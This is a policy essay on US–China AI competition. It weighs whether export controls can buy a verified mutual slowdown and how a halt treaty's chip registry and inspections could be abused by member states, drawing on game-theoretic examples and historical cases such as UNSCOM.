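In the first essay, Amodei would have American companies slow down only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed any further, he expects those projects to pull ahead, take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance over democracies. To protect the lead, he opposes selling China AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Shultz's (2026) critical commentary, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei also wants better security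 at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorized "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

Amodei also wants cooperation with China. He told CBS that the two countries might eventually agree on a speed limit for AI, though he expected this to be very difficult. The sequel describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In Amodei's plan, the controls lengthen the American lead to give more time for safety work, whereas Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttling to get China's agreement. A government that traded away its controls could no longer use them to protect its lead.

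The better use depends partly on how long a slowdown has to last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts China about six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. It also argues that Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down, so the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead. If a year is enough, Amodei's approach may work without a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have it try to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined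 to race.

### An example with two players

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If both countries race, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, one country wins and gets 100 points, and the other gets nothing. Stricter export controls raise the American chance of winning. If both countries slow down, the United States gets 45 points and China gets 20, because the deal preserves part of the American lead.

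With loose controls, the United States has a 60% chance of winning if no catastrophe happens, so racing is worth this much to each side:

United States: 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36

China: 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24

The table repeats the calculation for stricter controls.

| Controls | American chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the United States | Racing is worth, to China | Who prefers the deal (45 and 20)? |
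|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 36 | 24 | Only the United States |
| Tighter | 70% | 42 | 18 | Both |
| Strict | 90% | 54 | 6 | Only China |

Under loose controls, China would rather race than accept the deal. Tighter controls lower its expected payoff from racing below what the deal offers, which is the effect Goldstein and Salib want. Strict controls make the deal even more attractive to China, but the United States then expects to do better by racing. Both sides prefer this deal only while the American chance of winning is between about 67% and 75%.

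The same numbers show that a threat can be too strong to work in a bargain. China would have every reason to give in to avoid strict controls, but it would expect the United States to impose them whatever it agreed to, because the United States would gain more from imposing them (54 points) than from the deal (45). A milder threat is more believable as part of a bargain, because the United States would still prefer the deal to carrying it out.

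AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests intermediate export controls, though for commercial reasons rather than to get a deal. The quality of the chips that China may buy would depend on the performance of its own chips. The United States would then hold a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest one it could get.

The United States could also get China to agree without any new threat, by easing some controls as part of the deal. If this moved 5 points from the American side to the Chinese one, the deal would be worth 40 to the United States and 25 to China. Both countries would then prefer the deal even to racing with loose controls.

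Beliefs about the danger could matter more than threats or relief. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, they would prefer the original deal in every row of the table. But if strict controls gave the United States a lead long enough to proceed carefully, and this cut the risk to 20%, racing would be worth 72 points to it. If Amodei's plan for a safe lead succeeded, the United States would have much less reason to negotiate.

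### What verification changes

So far the example assumes that both countries keep their promises. A country that secretly raced while the other slowed down would be sure to win unless there was a catastrophe, so cheating would be worth 60 points to it, more than the deal offers either side. If there were no chance of detection, both would cheat, however strict the controls were.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, and that a violation ends the deal and returns both countries to the race under the tighter controls. For China, cheating is then worth

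60 × (1 − *d*) + 18 × *d*

which is less than the 20 points it gets by complying only if *d* is above 95%. The United States, which gets more from the deal, complies if *d* is above 83%. But if the United States would impose strict controls on a China that cheated, the 18 in the formula becomes 6, and a detection rate of 74% is enough. Controls held in reserve as a penalty can therefore make up for some weakness in verification.

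They also give the United States a reason to accuse China falsely, because it would get 54 points from racing under strict controls and only 45 from the deal. China would want verification too, if only to prove its innocence, and it could not accept evidence that only American officials had collected.

The tools for verifying a mutual slowdown are not ready. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that assessed AI risks for the US government. Harris expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump into direct negotiations with Xi, though he does not think a formal treaty could pass the Senate. Such an accident might make both governments want a deal overnight, but they would need longer to build the tools to check it.

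### The case for never trading controls

The best argument against trading export controls for a mutual slowdown is that China could promise to slow down, receive the chips, and break the promise the next year, and the United States could not take the chips back.

In the example, China accepts the deal under the tighter controls because racing would bring it only 18 points. If the United States then delivered enough chips as relief to return the odds to those under loose controls, racing would be worth 24 points to China, and China would do better to leave the deal than keep it.

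This objection is weaker if Washington can withdraw the relief, as with rented computing power, or if the chips must stay in monitored facilities, as the MIRI draft would require.

Some opponents doubt that China would keep its side of a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports talks but considers China largely unwilling to make and keep strong AI safety commitments. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. It argues that the United States has surrendered one industry after another to China over the past 25 years. The controls also depend on allies, who will be less willing to give up sales if they expect Washington to bargain away the restrictions.

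Anthropic goes further in a post about the year 2028, arguing that cooperation on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States tightens its export controls and defends its advantage in computing power. That could plausibly make China more willing to talk, but the post leaves out whether the United States would accept limits on itself. If it were winning easily, it might see no reason to, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a safety agreement that binds only China.

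### Do the controls cause the race?

Critics of the controls argue instead that a threat can't end a race that earlier threats helped start. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which considered the possibility that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the United States could secure a lasting advantage.

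This is a serious objection to the strictest controls, which leave China with 6 points in the example. The table includes only two options for China, racing and slowing down. But Chinese leaders might choose sabotage if it were worth more than 6 points to them and they didn't trust the deal on offer.

Chinese state media made a similar complaint about Amodei's essay. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI (Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). *China Daily* argued that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes it harder for the two countries to manage the risks together (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). These newspapers have an obvious interest in ending the controls. But Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times,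 *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, raises a related worry. It doesn't dispute that the controls may be sound, but says that putting them at the front of a proposed partnership "risks trading political room for manoeuvre for material leverage".

But the controls can't be the whole cause. China's drive to make its own chips began long before the United States restricted AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The controls also didn't stop Beijing from agreeing to an AI dialogue in September 2026. Restrictions now run in both directions. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China moving to keep its most capable models closed while American officials consider banning Chinese ones. Lifting the chip controls would remove one Chinese grievance, but each government would still fear what the other might do with its models.

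### Would China believe an American offer?

Export controls can persuade China to slow down only if China believes that the United States would ease them in return and would not reimpose them while China complied. The record of 2025 and 2026 gives China little reason to believe this.

| Date | What the United States did | What it got or was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 | |
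| July 2025 | Allowed them again | Renewed rare-earth exports, according to some American officials |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 | 25% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 to case-by-case review | |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips abroad | Public anger over Nvidia and Megaspeed |

The H20 decision came closest to a trade. Some Trump administration officials described it as part of the truce that resumed China's rare-earth exports, while Beijing called it a unilateral step, according to *এনভিডিয়া চিপ ডিল চীনের সাথে ডিল আমাদের এআই এজকে হ্রাস করে*, an article on the Bengali site বং-সময় সংবাদ. If the two governments disagreed about whether they had made a bargain, neither could hold the other to it. The article also warned that after including chips in trade negotiations, Washington might be unable to impose new controls without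 restarting the trade war.

The H200 decision looks even less like bargaining. Trump had already won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering chips, and Carnegie saw no sign that he received anything from China when he approved the sales six weeks later. The sales came with conditions that protected American interests. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists testing in the United States before export and a cap on shipments to China at half of Nvidia's domestic sales, neither of which required China to slow its AI development. Because the United States had already sold this relief for money, it could no longer offer it in return for restraint.

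Beijing also showed limited interest in the relief. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but the government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, partly because of concerns about tracking. An offer to Beijing would probably have to include something it wanted more, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment. Trump had not ruled out a Blackwell deal, according to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026).

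In November 2026, the United States tightened the controls again. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the remote-access rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without antagonizing China too much. The scandal involved alleged Chinese spying and smuggling, but China had not broken any agreement on AI, because none existed. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American controls depend more on lobbying and scandals in Washington than on how China develops AI.

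China has reason to doubt a US threat to throttle its AI. GZERO notes that Trump backed down in 2025 after China retaliated effectively in the trade war. Beijing could respond to a new threat by threatening American manufacturers with another shortage of rare earths.

This evidence concerns one administration. It doesn't show that a signed agreement with clear conditions would fail in the same way, because neither the H20 nor the H200 decision tested one.

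### Fixing the controls in law

Congress could make the threat more credible by taking the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to review, and possibly block, licenses to sell advanced AI chips to adversaries. It would also require BIS to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than the H200. Nvidia's lobbyists would then have to persuade Congress as well as the White House.

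The same law would make relief harder to promise. If the president offered Xi Blackwell chips in exchange for a verified slowdown, Congress would have to change the law before China could buy them. China has reason to doubt that Congress would do so, even after years of compliance. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia let its people leave freely after the Soviet Union collapsed, but Congress did not stop applying the amendment to Russia until 2012.

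Relief granted by the president alone can be just as unreliable. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration promised to waive sanctions that Congress had written into law. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

Congress could avoid both problems by putting the terms of the trade into the statute. BIS would have to refuse licenses by default, but the law would ease the controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China had declared its large clusters and stopped forbidden training runs. It would restore the controls if inspectors found a violation. China would know in advance what it had to do, and a new president could not change the terms alone, though a later Congress could.

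The terms would also have to bind American companies, or China would be accepting second place in return for chips. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence that those companies had slowed down, but only if Beijing trusted the evaluators.

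## Could a registry built for a halt serve one country's dominance?

A member of a halt coalition could also use the shared system for its own advantage. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China far more information about AI chips than BIS collects today, and it would gather those chips in places governments can easily reach. A member could use the registry to choose targets for spying or attack, or seize the chips on its own soil. It could leave the agreement and resume training before anyone else. It could also use the monitoring to surveil its own companies and citizens.

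### The register as a target list

The register would list every large cluster's address, its chips and the connections between them, and both the US and Chinese governments would receive it. Each would then know which buildings to target in an attack on the other's AI industry. Scher and colleagues consider some of this exposure useful, because a country is less likely to start a forbidden project if others can easily disable its data centers. But the list would be just as useful in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

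Intelligence agencies can already find the largest data centers, so they would learn most from the register about small clusters and military sites. Military operators must declare their chips even if their sites get less intrusive inspections.

This is a familiar problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is that monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame this obstacle in the START I treaty of 1991, which included a classified exchange of the coordinates of their strategic weapons. But both countries also had missile submarines that could survive an attack on those coordinates because they could hide, which data centers can't do.

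One safeguard is to limit who sees the information. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had an international agency keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later draft removes this limit for the United States and China, so neither has to trust the agency to report the other's violations. But both also get a detailed view of every other member's AI industry, while members such as France or Malaysia would not be guaranteed the same access.

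The draft also includes rules meant to prevent a member from using the agreement as an excuse for war. Members may not attack to take territory or change a government, and an attacker must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. But the Executive Council, which reviews each attack, decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

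### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programs. Its cameras and electricity logs eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. American military planners valued these messages, which had little to do with forbidden weapons. The US government told neither of the two men who led UNSCOM in those years, though the CIA informed their American deputy. An American official said the United States did not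 want its access to depend on a multinational body. Officials had considered the danger that the operation would discredit international arms control, but they thought it was unlikely to be discovered.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about another eavesdropping operation, meant to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. According to TIME, inspectors carried scanners from Israel in their backpacks to pick up the radios and cell phones of Iraqi security units, which also protected Saddam Hussein. American officials gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its airstrikes in December 1998.

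Several people noticed the secret transmissions before journalists did. UNSCOM's technicians detected unexplained radio bursts whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad reported the signals to Tehran. The British intercepted his report and asked the Americans about it in May 1997.

In January 1999, newspapers revealed the operation that UNSCOM knew about, and in March they revealed the hidden antennas. The US government confirmed the first story but would not comment on the second, so the account of the antennas rests on unnamed officials and documents. Rolf Ekeus, a former head of UNSCOM, doubted that account because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relays apart. If the account is right, a country can examine monitoring equipment repeatedly and still miss what is inside.

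An article on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS, 1999) argues that the revelations killed UNSCOM. That seems too strong, since Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the revelations. But they supported Iraq's long-standing complaint about espionage and made it harder for inspectors to return. Inspectors were still shut out in August 2000, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), and the CIA said it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons without them. The United States may have learned about troop movements, but it had also helped discredit an inspection system it still needed.

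A UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The MIRI draft instead relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies. This may work between those two countries, because each would have inspectors in the other and would lose them if it abused the system. Iraq had no such leverage over the United States, and most other members of a halt coalition would have little.

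### Seizing chips that are already in one place

A government that wanted to take over its country's AI chips would need to know where they are and have the legal power to take them. The register provides their locations, and the draft makes them easier to take over by requiring members to keep them in a manageable number of facilities. Companies would still own the chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored sites. A president could use the same power to combine the chips of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in a national AI project.

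Spreading the chips over more sites within one country would not help much, because a government that can send police to one data center can also send them to five. Long-distance connections would slow a training run that used all five, but inspectors would also have more sites to watch. The draft lets the technical body order members to consolidate their chips further if there are too many sites to monitor.

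Joint custody is a better answer. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government left the agreement. A host could also seize the chips for its own use, but they would soon stop working if they had locks that required regular approval from several governments. However, engineers have not yet built locks that could withstand a capable state, and the United States would be giving up physical control of an industry in which it has a large lead.

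### Leaving the agreement and training first

The danger is that a country could expel the inspectors and keep its chips. A country that follows the withdrawal rules gains little, because it must give up its large clusters during the 12-month notice period. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in past treaties.

Suppose it has 100,000 H100-equivalents in one network, with its code and data ready, and runs them at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. It wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the draft's legal limit:

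100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) = 2.53 million seconds, or 29 days

The table repeats the calculation for other quantities of chips, using Epoch AI's estimates. It assumes that all the chips work together equally well, which is optimistic if they are spread over several sites.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the run finished after 5 days |
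|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 | 36 days | 14% |
| The example | 100,000 | 29 days | 17% |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 10 days | 51% |
| Huawei's forecast output for 2026 | 880,000 | 3.3 days | All of it |

The five-day column matters because the draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the Executive Council orders an inspection, the country has another 24 hours to open the site. In the example, that leaves 23 days to notice the run, get the Council to agree and stop the training. If other countries needed two weeks to decide on a response and carry it out, they would have to notice the run within nine days. With 880,000 chips, the run would be over before the explanation was due.

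Members could skip these steps in an emergency, but they would still need evidence. The register would not provide it in time, because members update it every 90 days, long enough for three runs like the one in the example. Inspectors or sensors would have to report continuously from inside the data center, and other members would have to treat the removal of either as an alarm. If inspectors had physically limited the connections between chips, the country would also need time to replace the equipment.

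Finishing a run would not necessarily give the country a decisive advantage. The researchers behind the hardwired pause expect that a model well beyond today's best would need far more computing power. The 29 days are better understood as the time others have to stop the first big step.

The United States would gain most from suddenly abandoning a halt, since it has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If each country used a tenth of its chips (about 1.4 million and 200,000 H100-equivalents, on Epoch AI's estimates), the same training run would take the United States two days and China 15. A halt that leaves existing chips in place preserves this advantage, which gives Beijing a reason to ask for joint custody or a cap on American chips.

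Governments could lengthen the warning time by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against destruction because people would lose the AI services that the agreement is supposed to preserve. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce it, would be enough to stop rogue states. It may be enough to stop a small country, but nobody has a reliable way to force the United States or China to stop within a month.

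### Using the system at home

A government could abuse the agreement without leaving it. Because each government would report its own companies' training runs to the technical body, officials could delay reports from companies they disliked or pass one company's methods to a competitor they favored. In a country without independent courts, they could deny computing power to a newspaper or an opposition group by claiming that its chips posed a risk.

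Researchers would also face surveillance, through the interviews and job tracking meant to enforce the limits on research. The earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also proposed monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", but the later version drops that word. Employment records alone would help a government pressure a scientist who had criticized it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers, but they argue that continuing the race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument for readers who think such a system is likely soon, but others would have to accept new surveillance now to prevent something they doubt will happen.

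The proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. Narrow powers and transparency could help where courts and journalists can enforce them. Multilateral control would do less, because foreign inspectors would be looking for forbidden training, and a government can persecute its critics without training a model. The draft's whistleblower protections are similarly limited to people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction, so an official who revealed that the government was using chip records against a political party might get no protection. A halt agreement could fix this by making such misuse a violation.

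### Is a halt coalition like a wartime alliance?

Members have less reason to exploit the system if they fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a halt would therefore resemble a defensive military alliance. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that the United States and China would likewise put aside their rivalry once they saw superintelligence as a comparable threat.

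MIRI concedes that critics could reasonably question whether the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat. Whether it is external matters most for the four kinds of abuse described here. Britain could not have won the war by secretly building its own Nazi army, but a member of a halt coalition might believe it could build a superintelligence and control it. The essay describes a scenario in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. If the second power later became more optimistic, it would have a motive to leave the coalition and a detailed record of its rival's chips.

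A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's *The Coalition* pointed out that the two countries could also form an alliance without sharing this fear. Each might want to keep powerful AI away from everyone else, much as the United States and Russia worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The commenter welcomed such an alliance as a way to prevent proliferation and hoped that its members would come to understand the danger before they built powerful AI themselves. But until then, the register and the export controls would protect the two countries' lead over the rest of the world.

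The MIRI draft differs from that arrangement because it forbids even the United States and China from building superintelligence. That might not reassure a country outside the agreement, which could not buy new chips and might be attacked for starting a large project. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt even if some countries refused to join. The same control would let the coalition's leading members demand concessions on trade or military bases in exchange for computing power, which the draft doesn't forbid.

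Wartime alliances also tend to end once the threat is gone. China's civil war resumed after Japan's defeat, and the Soviet Union and the West became enemies within a few years. MIRI notes that allies often start planning for the postwar world before the war ends, and sees this as a chance to prepare for a safe end to the halt. Members could also use the halt to prepare for the next race, and they would know exactly how many chips each competitor had.
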